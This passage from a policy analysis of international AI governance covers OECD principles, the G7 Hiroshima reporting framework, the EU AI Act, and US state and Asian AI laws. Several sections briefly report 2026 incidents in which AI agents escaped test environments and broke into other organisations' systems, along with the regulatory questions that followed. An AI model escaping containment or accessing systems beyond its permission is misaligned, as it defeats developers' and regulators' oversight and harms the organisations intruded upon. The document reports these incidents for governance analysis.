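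One departure can also lead to others. If a partner that accounts for a tenth of that first company's business then switches to the rival format, the company's p falls from 0.45 to 0.35 and it leaves too, which lowers p for everyone who deals with it. A format can therefore look stable for some time after the leader has gone and then lose its remaining users quickly.

The model assumes that the leader has another format to switch to. If the leader stops using the current format without offering a replacement, a member that leaves gains nothing and still incurs k, so any member with at least one remaining partner does better to stay. A rival American format would therefore threaten the Hiroshima framework more than American indifference would. The September 2026 accord is not such a rival so far, because its findings go to company boards and customers have nothing to compare. That could change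 if the auditors' reports became public and buyers began to ask for them.

Some statistical evidence supports the idea that coordination lasts. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) compares organisations by purpose. Technical and scientific organisations, its rough proxy for coordination and standard-setting, die at about half the rate of economic ones. The gap may partly reflect how badly some economic organisations have done, especially those set up to manage the prices of commodities such as tin and bauxite. Survival is also weak evidence that a commitment changes behaviour. A company may answer the Hiroshima questionnaire because everyone else does, even if the answers have no effect on how it tests its models.

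### Safety as a public good

Testing itself is a different problem. If developers check before release whether their models can help with biological weapons, they protect people everywhere, including in countries whose own companies do no testing. The value of a commitment to test depends on how much of the dangerous activity it still covers.

Let each member pay c to keep the commitment and gain b times s, where s is coverage. The pact is worth keeping for its members when bs ≥ c. With b = 10 and c = 3, coverage has to be at least 0.3. A leading state with 13% of the activity takes little with it when it leaves, while one with 75% takes almost everything:

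| Case | Coverage (s) | Gain to each member (bs) | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with 13% of emissions leaves a climate pact | 0.87 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Leader with 75% of frontier computing leaves an AI pact, and its firms stop complying | 0.25 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| The same leader leaves, but firms doing 60% of its activity still comply | 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The values of b and c are illustrative, and the two shares are round assumptions meant to resemble the American position in each field. The investment estimates that Kerry and colleagues cite allow a rough check on the second share. In those estimates, the United States accounts for 84% of the combined total for the United States, China, France and Germany. With that share, an American exit would leave coverage of only 0.16, although the estimates measure investment rather than computing power and leave out other countries.

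The third case matters most for AI. A government can leave a pact while its companies continue to follow it, because the Hiroshima code and the safety pledges address companies directly. In the example, compliance by firms responsible for one-fifteenth of the leader's activity would raise coverage from 0.25 to the threshold of 0.3. Such a small share is enough only because the cost, c, is low. If c were 6, the threshold would be 0.6, and firms doing nearly half of the leader's activity would have to comply. Natorski (2025) gives a reason for caution in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that states keep the decisive say over soft-law commitments on AI, including how they put them into practice.

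The straight-line relation between coverage and benefit is also doubtful for AI. Every tonne of carbon that a country avoids helps a little, whatever others emit. But if one careless developer releases a model that helps people make weapons, everyone else's testing may count for much less. If the benefit grows with the fourth power of coverage, so that the last few developers matter most, the threshold rises from 0.3 to about 0.74 with the same b and c. The climate pact still holds with coverage of 0.87, but the AI pact now fails at 0.70, even though it still covers most American activity. The right curve depends on the danger, and the steeper one seems more plausible for a catastrophe that a single model could cause.

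Even when the pact is worth keeping, a member can do better by leaving while the others stay. In the climate pact, a member with 5% of the activity gains 8.7 and pays 3 if it stays, for a net gain of 5.7. If it leaves, coverage drops to 0.82, so it still gains 8.2 and pays nothing. Only a member with at least 30% of the activity would lose more by leaving than it saved. The condition bs ≥ c shows that the members would be worse off if the whole pact collapsed, but it doesn't give any single member a reason to pay.

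So the pact needs members to make their own effort conditional on what others do. In the harshest form, everyone stops as soon as anyone leaves. The 5% member then gets 5.7 every year if it stays, or 8.2 for one year and nothing afterwards if it leaves. It stays if it values next year's gains at more than about 30% of this year's. In an AI pact with coverage of 0.35, just above the threshold, a member of the same size would have to value next year's gains at more than 83% of this year's. A pact that only just survives the leader's exit is therefore much easier to unravel.

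But the threat isn't very believable. If the 5% member left the climate pact, the others would still gain 5.2 a year by carrying on, so stopping would hurt them too. A milder condition is easier to keep. Members could share test results and incident reports only with those who also contribute, so that leaving would hurt the member that left but not the others.

Hale's private benefit could also help a pact last. In the AI pact with coverage of 0.25, a private benefit of 0.5, a sixth of the cost, is enough to make the pact worth keeping for its members. Removing the temptation to leave takes a much larger private benefit. A member with 5% of the activity would need 2.5, most of the cost.

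Hale also argues that flexible pledges hold up well when one country breaks its word, because countries that promised only what they would do anyway have no new reason to quit. He notes that the other big emitters all reaffirmed the Paris climate agreement after the United States announced in 2017 that it would withdraw. This is a strong argument that such pledges can last, but it does little to show that they have any effect, since a pledge can last indefinitely without changing anyone's conduct if members would have done the same without it. The Hiroshima code may also have had little effect, since it largely matched policies that G7 members already had.

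### What happened to organisations that lost members

Almost all the evidence on real departures comes from formal organisations, which the studies define as bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The OECD meets this definition, but the AI Principles and the Hiroshima code don't, because they are texts. The results are therefore better evidence about whether the OECD will still exist to maintain the texts than about whether anyone will follow them.

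Intergovernmental organisations disappear more often than theorists long assumed. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of the 561 created between 1815 and 2005, or 39%, had ceased to exist. Those with large and varied memberships survived better, and states often preferred setting up a new organisation to reforming an old one. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading reason organisations cease to exist.

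Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked why some organisations survive shocks that end others. They tracked 150 bodies, sampled to represent different regions and policy fields, from 1815 to 2014. By the end, 36 had died, 16 had given way to a successor and 9 had merged into another organisation. The OECD itself replaced an earlier European body in 1961, and GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work resembles the third outcome.

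Secretariat size was the only factor clearly linked to whether organisations survived. Across the models, those with more than 50 staff faced between a tenth and a quarter of the risk of death that smaller ones did. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations. The balance of power among members made no significant difference, which fits poorly with hegemonic stability theory. Clauses that let members withdraw from the treaty or amend it made no significant difference either. Organisations with stronger powers, such as settling disputes, were less likely to be replaced.

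There are two reasons to discount the staffing result somewhat. First, strong states fund the organisations they want to keep, so a large staff may reflect their support rather than independently cause survival. Second, Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 bodies, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they counted the body as small, which could make small bodies look more fragile than they were. Still, the finding suggests that the AI Principles, which have the OECD's large permanent staff behind them, are more likely to last than the G7 process, which has no secretariat of its own.

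The 2024 study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas covers 532 international organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. On average, a member's withdrawal had no significant effect on whether the organisation died in the following year. The number of members leaving had no significant effect either, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, had argued that the risk rises when a larger share of members leaves.

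It seems to matter which member leaves. An organisation's risk of death was about five times as high after a founding member withdrew, though only 0.7% of organisations die in an average year, so the increased risk would still be only around 4%. Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982, when new technology had cut demand for tin, and the council could not have kept the price up for long with or without them. The United States co-founded GPAI, so its exit would be a founder's withdrawal, which carries the higher risk.

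The same study reports the opposite for economically powerful members, whose departure appears to help organisations survive. The estimate is extreme, probably only because no organisation died within a year of such an exit. At the usual rate, one would expect fewer than one death in the year after these 100 exits, so the result can't show much. The longer record is more useful. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, five eventually died. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and none of them died.

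The history of the UN Industrial Development Organization shows that the effect of a powerful member's exit depends heavily on how the other members respond. When the United States left in the mid-1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider this a possible case of contagion, which is rare but more likely when the first country to leave is powerful. They add that several countries may simply have had the same complaint.

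Withdrawals from international organisations are often temporary. The pair count 387 between 1914 and 2022, find that about half of the countries that leave come back, and estimate that about 90% of threats to withdraw are not carried out. The United States rejoined six of the 12 organisations it had left. The time between announcing its exit and returning ranged from five years at the International Labour Organization to 52 at a council for marine research, with a median of 14. If the United States stayed out of an AI commitment for 14 years, developers would release many generations of models before it returned.

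*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that states had closed down and found that in 21 cases some of their legal arrangements or assets continued elsewhere. The text of a commitment is even easier to carry over, since nobody has to transfer staff or buildings.

An organisation can also survive while doing almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations since 1950 by how active they were. About 52% were working, 10% were essentially dead and nearly 38% were "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. The working ones tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and act with some independence. Zombies outnumbered dead organisations by nearly four to one, so counting only deaths would miss most of the failures. Gray has since proposed comparing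 an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. That is a better test for GPAI than its membership list, which could stay the same even if the experts stopped meeting.

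## OECD principles written into law

When a legislature copies part of a commitment into a statute, that part no longer depends on whether the organisation that wrote it stays active and, outside the United States, depends less on American support. But legislators rarely copy a whole text, and they have mostly taken just the definition of an AI system from the OECD principles.

### How the definition spread

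A law on AI has to define AI. Lawmakers who borrow an agreed definition avoid a long argument, and companies that operate in several countries have fewer definitions to satisfy. The US Congress was early to borrow from the OECD. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, uses the OECD's 2019 wording when it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

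Biden's executive order of October 2023 took its definition from that act. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the AI policy order he signed three days later refers to the same definition. Only Congress can repeal the act, and nobody had much reason to seek its repeal.

The OECD and the EU borrowed from each other in defining AI. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. According to *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, member countries agreed to pursue the change urgently, ahead of a fuller review, partly to align the definition with rule-making in the EU and Japan. One addition was the word "content", to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text or images. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had already listed content among the outputs of AI in April 2021.

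EU negotiators agreed on the Act a month after the OECD's revision. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* points out that recital 12 of the Act calls for a definition of AI closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, was drafting a treaty on AI at the same time. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says the drafters took their definition from the OECD's revised text, both for its quality and to help harmonise AI governance around the world.

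The table compares the OECD's current text with the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and with the treaty.

| Element | OECD, revised 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Council of Europe convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A machine-based system | Same | Same |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Same | Same |
| How it works | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same | Same |
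| Outputs | Such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Same | Same |
| Effect on physical or virtual environments | "can influence" | "can influence" | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | A separate sentence notes that systems differ in it | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | As in the OECD text |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | The same sentence notes that systems differ in it | A system "may exhibit" it | As in the OECD text |

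The phrase about autonomy in the EU's AI Act comes from the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system. The OECD dropped it in 2023 because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU kept the phrase and moved it into the main sentence of its definition, where it does describe a single system. The OECD says only that systems differ in autonomy, while the Act makes autonomy part of the test for what counts as an AI system. A company could therefore argue that a program with no autonomy falls outside the law.

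Regulators then have to explain what the words mean in practice. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) tell companies not to apply the definition mechanically and to look at each system's characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Standards bodies also write technical standards that help companies show they comply. NIST, the American standards agency, used the OECD's system for classifying AI in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

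Once the definition is in the AI Act, a change of policy in one country has little effect on it. To remove it, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would both have to approve it. Companies and regulators would also have to redo work based on the old wording.

### Copied wording and copied duties

The OECD's definition of AI has proved durable partly because it imposes no obligations, so governments can use it in opposite policies. Trump's January 2025 order relied on wording derived from it to remove rules on AI developers, and the EU used similar wording to impose them.

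Duties are harder to trace. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an earlier version of Habuka and Socol de la Osa's study, describes how a national law could draw on the Hiroshima code by referring to it, formally incorporating it or having content consistent with it. Consistent content is weak evidence of influence, because lawmakers may have had the same idea independently. The CSIS paper adds that a voluntary code can have legal effects even without a new statute, for example if companies refer to it in contracts or a court uses it to decide whether a developer was negligent.

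The AI Act's bans on certain uses, its list of high-risk systems and its fines have no counterpart in the OECD principles. Where the Act overlaps with international texts, the EU sometimes acted first. The OECD added its passage on overriding and repairing misbehaving systems in May 2024, after EU lawmakers had settled the Act's rules on human oversight. The European Parliament voted for duties on the largest models in June 2023, four months before the G7 issued the Hiroshima code. The EU would probably have enacted most of the Act without the OECD principles or the Hiroshima code.

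The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's treaty lists the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code among the texts the drafters considered. The treaty's duties are binding in form but leave governments a lot of discretion. A government must "adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but according to the explanatory report, these can be existing laws or even non-binding guidance. A country with a voluntary code and good human rights laws could therefore ratify the treaty and change very little.

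The treaty isn't in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Eunews. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so ratification adds little to what European law already requires of them.

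The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, under Biden, and has neither ratified it nor withdrawn its signature. Ten of the 21 signatories joined after Trump returned to office, including Japan and Canada on 11 February 2025, the day the United States declined to sign the Paris summit statement. The change in US policy didn't stop other governments from signing, but it may have made ratification seem less urgent, and signing without ratifying commits them to little.

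### Japan, Korea and the American states

Japan's AI Promotion Act took effect on 1 September 2025. It lets ministries ask companies for information, study cases of misuse and issue guidance, but carries no direct penalties. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, traces the thinking behind it to 2016, when Japan proposed to the G7 eight principles for AI research that later contributed to the OECD principles. So where the act resembles the OECD text, Japan may be following its own earlier ideas.

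International texts had more visible influence on the business guidelines that Japan published in April 2024. The guidelines draw on work by the OECD, GPAI and the G7, as well as on NIST's framework and the AI Act, and the government updated them twice in the following year. Japanese companies tend to follow such guidelines because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later. Since May 2025 ministries have applied the guidelines' principles when they buy generative AI, which may put more pressure on suppliers than the act does.

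According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, Japan's governing party proposed a stricter law in February 2024, aimed at advanced models with a large effect on society. The milder act came after the American change of policy, but a mild law was likely anyway, because the Japanese economy ministry had already concluded in 2021 that AI governance should rely mainly on soft law for the time being.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since 22 January 2026, is stricter. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks. The act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Korea had also built the principles into its national strategy and ethical standards, according to a review by the OECD (2024). But the act's category for "high-impact" AI and its requirement that large foreign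 companies appoint a local representative look more like the EU's law. The OECD text probably helped with vocabulary and general aims, while the EU provided a model for the duties.

California's SB 53 also borrows from the OECD in defining an AI model as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The duties it places on developers have more direct sources. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 then required developers to publish the kind of safety framework that several already published voluntarily. The companies' promises therefore seem to have influenced the law more than anything governments had agreed at the OECD or the G7, and California would probably have legislated without the Hiroshima code.

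### Laws that now require what companies promised

Several of these laws are legal backstops for promises that companies had already made. They differ greatly in strength.

| Law | Main duties close to earlier promises | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model and publish a summary of its training data; for the most capable models, also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
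| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
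| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Inform users, label some AI-generated content, manage the risks of the largest models | 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace period for fines |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Cooperate with government measures | None | In force since 1 September 2025 |

SB 53 makes a company's own promise enforceable. A large developer writes its own framework, and California can fine the developer for breaking it or for making misleading statements about its risks. This protects the promise if the company loses interest in it, but the company still decides how much to promise. A fine of $1 million is small for a business with billions in revenue. Publicity and the legal trouble that may follow a proven violation probably deter such a company more.

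The EU has tied a voluntary code to a binding law, the AI Act. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. A company that ignores the Hiroshima code does not have to show compliance in another way.

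The EU's rules also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe, whatever the policy in Washington. This raises coverage in the earlier model, since the law applies to firms whose home government has lost interest in the commitment. A developer could avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would give up a large market.

The OECD's September 2026 article *Bridging frameworks* gives a rough idea of how much European law overlaps with the Hiroshima code. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the second version of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions concerned matters that the EU's rules cover, and that 58% of those showed strong or partial alignment. This means that fewer than half of all the questions align even partially with the EU's rules. The overlap doesn't show that the EU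 copied the G7, because the OECD wrote this version of the questionnaire after the Act was in force.

European enforcement is only beginning. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test came from the incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews broke the story in mid-October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and Stanciuc (2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

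The Commission may find that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree on this question. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some of the agents escaped from test environments. The Hiroshima code covers this stage because its commitments include managing risks throughout development. If the lawyers who read the Act narrowly are right, those commitments remain purely voluntary, with no backing from European law, during one of the most dangerous stages of a model's life.

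### What the OECD's reviews measure

The OECD checks whether governments are implementing its AI principles, and its 2024 review concluded that they were. The review's main evidence is a database that national officials update twice a year. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by the EU and the 46 governments that then adhered to the principles. Forty-one of those 46 governments had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries anywhere had one in 2017.

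These figures show that governments were active on AI, but not how much of that activity the principles caused or whether it made any AI system safer or fairer. Adherents and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each, while the other 23 jurisdictions reported about seven each. But most adherents are rich countries, which have more money for AI policy and may be more diligent about reporting to the OECD. Almost every government became interested in AI after 2017, so many of the strategies would have appeared without the principles.

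Some of the evidence in the review supports this objection. The OECD found that mechanisms to monitor and evaluate national strategies were "still rare". Governments said their main difficulty was turning general principles into practical measures, and several thought the principles needed regulation alongside them. One wanted more work on whether the principles are effective, especially for frontier systems. Most governments still reported benefits from adhering, such as guidance when they drafted policy. That is decent evidence that officials read the principles, though governments have an incentive to describe commitments they have made as useful.

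The OECD.AI Index, a technical paper published by the OECD in February 2026, combines 28 indicators to compare how countries are carrying out the OECD's recommendations. It covers the five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research and skills, but leaves out the five principles for those who build and run AI. A country could therefore improve its score while its companies became less careful.

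Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that indexes of countries' readiness for AI reward formal strategies and patents and overlook places that adopt the technology without them, especially in Latin America. Castro (2026), in *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, likewise warns that government strategies don't automatically have real-world effects. Both criticisms apply to counting national strategies, though neither was written about the OECD's index. A better test would compare how similar companies or agencies use AI in countries that did and did not copy a principle into law.

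### European delays and American attempts to override state law

A law is harder to undo than a voluntary commitment, but legislators can still postpone it. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delayed rules would give legal force in Europe to much of what the OECD principles recommend on fairness, records and accountability.

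One official reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards to tell them how to comply, and the standards weren't ready, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. So relying on standards bodies to build on the law can also delay it. American complaints about European regulation, like those Vance made in Paris, may have added to the pressure. But if the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have relaxed the rules for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American companies. Those rules stayed on schedule, and the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

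The Omnibus also tightened the Act in places. It added bans on using AI to generate sexual images of people without their consent, which applied from 2 December 2026. From the same date, providers of generative systems already on the market before August had to mark their output as AI-generated, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Marking such content is one of the actions in the Hiroshima code, and EU law now requires it, though later than the EU first planned.

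Sometimes the process fails before a law passes. Canada helped found GPAI and supports the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code, and its government proposed a binding AI law in 2022. The bill died in January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, when the prime minister suspended Parliament during a political crisis. A dispute over how to respond to Trump's threatened tariffs helped cause the crisis, but American AI policy played no part in it.

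The US federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to tie some broadband funding to whether states had such laws. The order also called for a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

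The order can't cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself. A court would have to strike them down, or Congress would have to override them with a new law. The impasse in Congress and Trump's opposition to federal AI legislation indirectly protect the state laws, because overriding them reliably would take a federal law. But the threat of lawsuits and lost funding may still discourage other states from copying California. If Congress did override the state laws without imposing duties of its own, no domestic law would require American developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's rules would be the main remaining legal safeguard.

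## Company reporting under the G7 Hiroshima code

European and Californian law requires developers to disclose some of what they do about risk, but reporting under the Hiroshima framework is voluntary. The framework is a useful test of whether non-binding commitments last, because the OECD opened it just after Trump returned to office. Companies have therefore filed every report under an American administration that was cool or hostile towards international AI governance.

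### How the framework works

Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member country or another country that adheres to the OECD principles. Participants in the first round included Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. But the location rule excludes companies from some countries that support the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counts 13 such countries in the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. China belongs to none of the eligible groups, so Chinese developers can't report either.

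The questions fall under seven themes, which together cover the code's eleven actions:

- Risk identification: how the company classifies risks and tests for them before and after release.
- Risk management and security: how it acts on the results and protects its models and data.
- Transparency: what it publishes about the abilities and limits of its systems.
- Governance: who is responsible for risk and how the company handles incidents.
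- Content authentication: how people can tell that they are dealing with AI or its output.
- Research: how the company invests in making AI safer.
- Human and global interests: what it does for education, development and similar causes.

The company attests that its answers (39 in the first version) are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full without verifying them. The OECD's only sanction is removal from the public list. It can remove a company for missing a deadline and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, for ignoring a request for more information or acting inconsistently with its own report. Somebody else, perhaps a journalist or a regulator, would probably have to point out such an inconsistency.

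Companies in the first round asked for structured answers, clearer guidance and separate modules for different kinds of organisation, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, launched in May 2026, gave them much of this. In 2025 the OECD asked an open question about how companies define and classify AI risks. Companies now tick boxes, for example to indicate that they keep their own classification of risks or have set levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards. They then explain in writing when they would consider a severe risk "unreasonable". A company without formal thresholds can describe how it makes such decisions.

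A company can tick new boxes to report that it isolates test environments from outside networks, restricts internet access during tests or involves a national AI security institute in its evaluations. The boxes on isolation have become more important since AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, because outsiders can now compare a company's answers with what happened.

Some companies that file reports helped to write the questions. Microsoft took part in the informal task force that developed version 2.0 of the form, according to IT Brief Australia, and Salesforce also contributed. Their involvement probably made the form easier to complete, and may have made it less demanding. Under copyright, for instance, one of the "safeguards" a company can tick is that its training "comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". This resembles a legal defence of training on other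 people's work more than a precaution, and authors or publishers seem unlikely to have suggested it.

### Who has reported

By 19 November 2026, the date of the newest entry, the OECD's list held 60 reports, 25 of them published in 2025 and 35 in 2026.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November | Organisations that filed in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 5 |
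| Canada | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Others | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 35 | 16 |

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 (64%) filed again in 2026. Five of the seven American organisations returned (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce), as did 11 of the 18 others. The American rate was slightly higher, but one fewer American report would have put it below the others'. Still, there is no sign of the American retreat one would expect if these companies had been reporting mainly to please the US government.

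Of the thirteen companies that committed at the launch to report, five of the six American ones and five of the seven Japanese ones have filed in both years. The filings don't show American companies losing interest faster than Japanese ones, although the list of pledges to use version 2.0 had seemed to. Anthropic and NTT, which weren't on that list, both filed. Amazon, Preferred Networks and SoftBank pledged to report but hadn't done so by 19 November.

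Pledges have been a poor guide to who will report. More than 50 organisations made one (OECD, 2026), but only about 20 of them had filed by 19 November. The French developer Mistral AI is among those that had not. Some may just be late. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but *Inside AI risk management* gives a cut-off of 15 January 2027. Five of the nine earlier participants that haven't filed again had pledged to do so, and if all five file, the return rate will rise to 84%.

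The OECD has not strictly enforced its twelve-month rule. Nineteen of the first 25 reports appeared by the end of April 2025, so the next reports from those companies were due by April 2026, but the OECD did not launch the new form until 28 May. It had little basis for removing companies over a delay it had helped to cause.

Most of the newcomers in 2026 were French. France held the G7 presidency that year and hosted the launch of version 2.0 in Paris, and its ten reporting organizations include RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Japan had also kept promoting the framework. Japan's communications ministry and the Indian company Infosys were among the hosts of an event on the framework in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. This fits Snidal's argument that a group of middle-sized states can take over from a leading one, at least when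 the task takes as little effort as promoting a questionnaire.

The number of reports rose by 40%, but coverage of model developers grew much less, because most of the newcomers use AI or build applications with it. The main exception is Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train some of the most capable models, reported in both years. Meta, Nvidia and xAI reported in neither, so only half of the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord with Trump have reported under the Hiroshima code.

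The American companies also took little risk by staying, since the administration has not told them to stop and a report can take very little work to write. Their return shows that the framework can last while the American government is indifferent to it, but not that it would last if the government openly opposed it or if a rival reporting form appeared.

### What the reports contain

In September 2025 the OECD published its analysis of the first 20 reports. In its announcement, carried by Zawya as *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the OECD said leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The announcement goes further than the evidence allows, because the OECD had only one round of reports, too few to measure growth in transparency efforts, and had not checked whether the companies did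 what they described.

In its early review of 19 reports, the OECD found that large companies often concentrated on risks to society as a whole, such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations worried more about risks in their own sectors. Companies that sell to consumers frequently published details of their models, but those that sell to other businesses often shared them only with clients. Companies differed widely in how much they disclosed about training data. A few large technology companies led the adoption of watermarks and other tools for identifying AI-generated content.

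Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. They found the reports hard to compare. Their table of submissions lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, Anthropic's at 10 and that of MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, at 22. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore find that one had described its models and the other its company-wide practices.

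The answers were also hard to check. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something and so encouraged it to confirm that it had a policy without explaining what the policy required. They also noticed that developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes wrote less specific answers and referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere, even though they had the staff to answer in detail.

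Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, and Joshua Meltzer, who co-wrote the study, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. Brookings discloses both facts. The study criticizes large developers, which suggests that these ties didn't soften its findings much. Its recommendations are milder, relying on guidance and incentives rather than compulsory checks.

The tick-boxes have made the second round's answers easier to count. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with limited supervision. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying risks from agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. The OECD could not have produced this count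 from the 2025 form, which had no question about agents. Ticking a box takes even less effort than writing a vague paragraph, though, and the answers are still the companies' own descriptions.

### Comparing a company's answers over time

The new form makes it difficult to compare a company's answers across the first two rounds, which would be the obvious way to find out whether reporting changes anything. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a long answer to the question about classifying risks. It describes the company's Preparedness Framework, under which a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before development can continue. On the 2026 form, OpenAI would report the same policy by ticking capability thresholds and writing an answer to the new question about unreasonable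 risks, so its answers would look different even if nothing at the company had changed.

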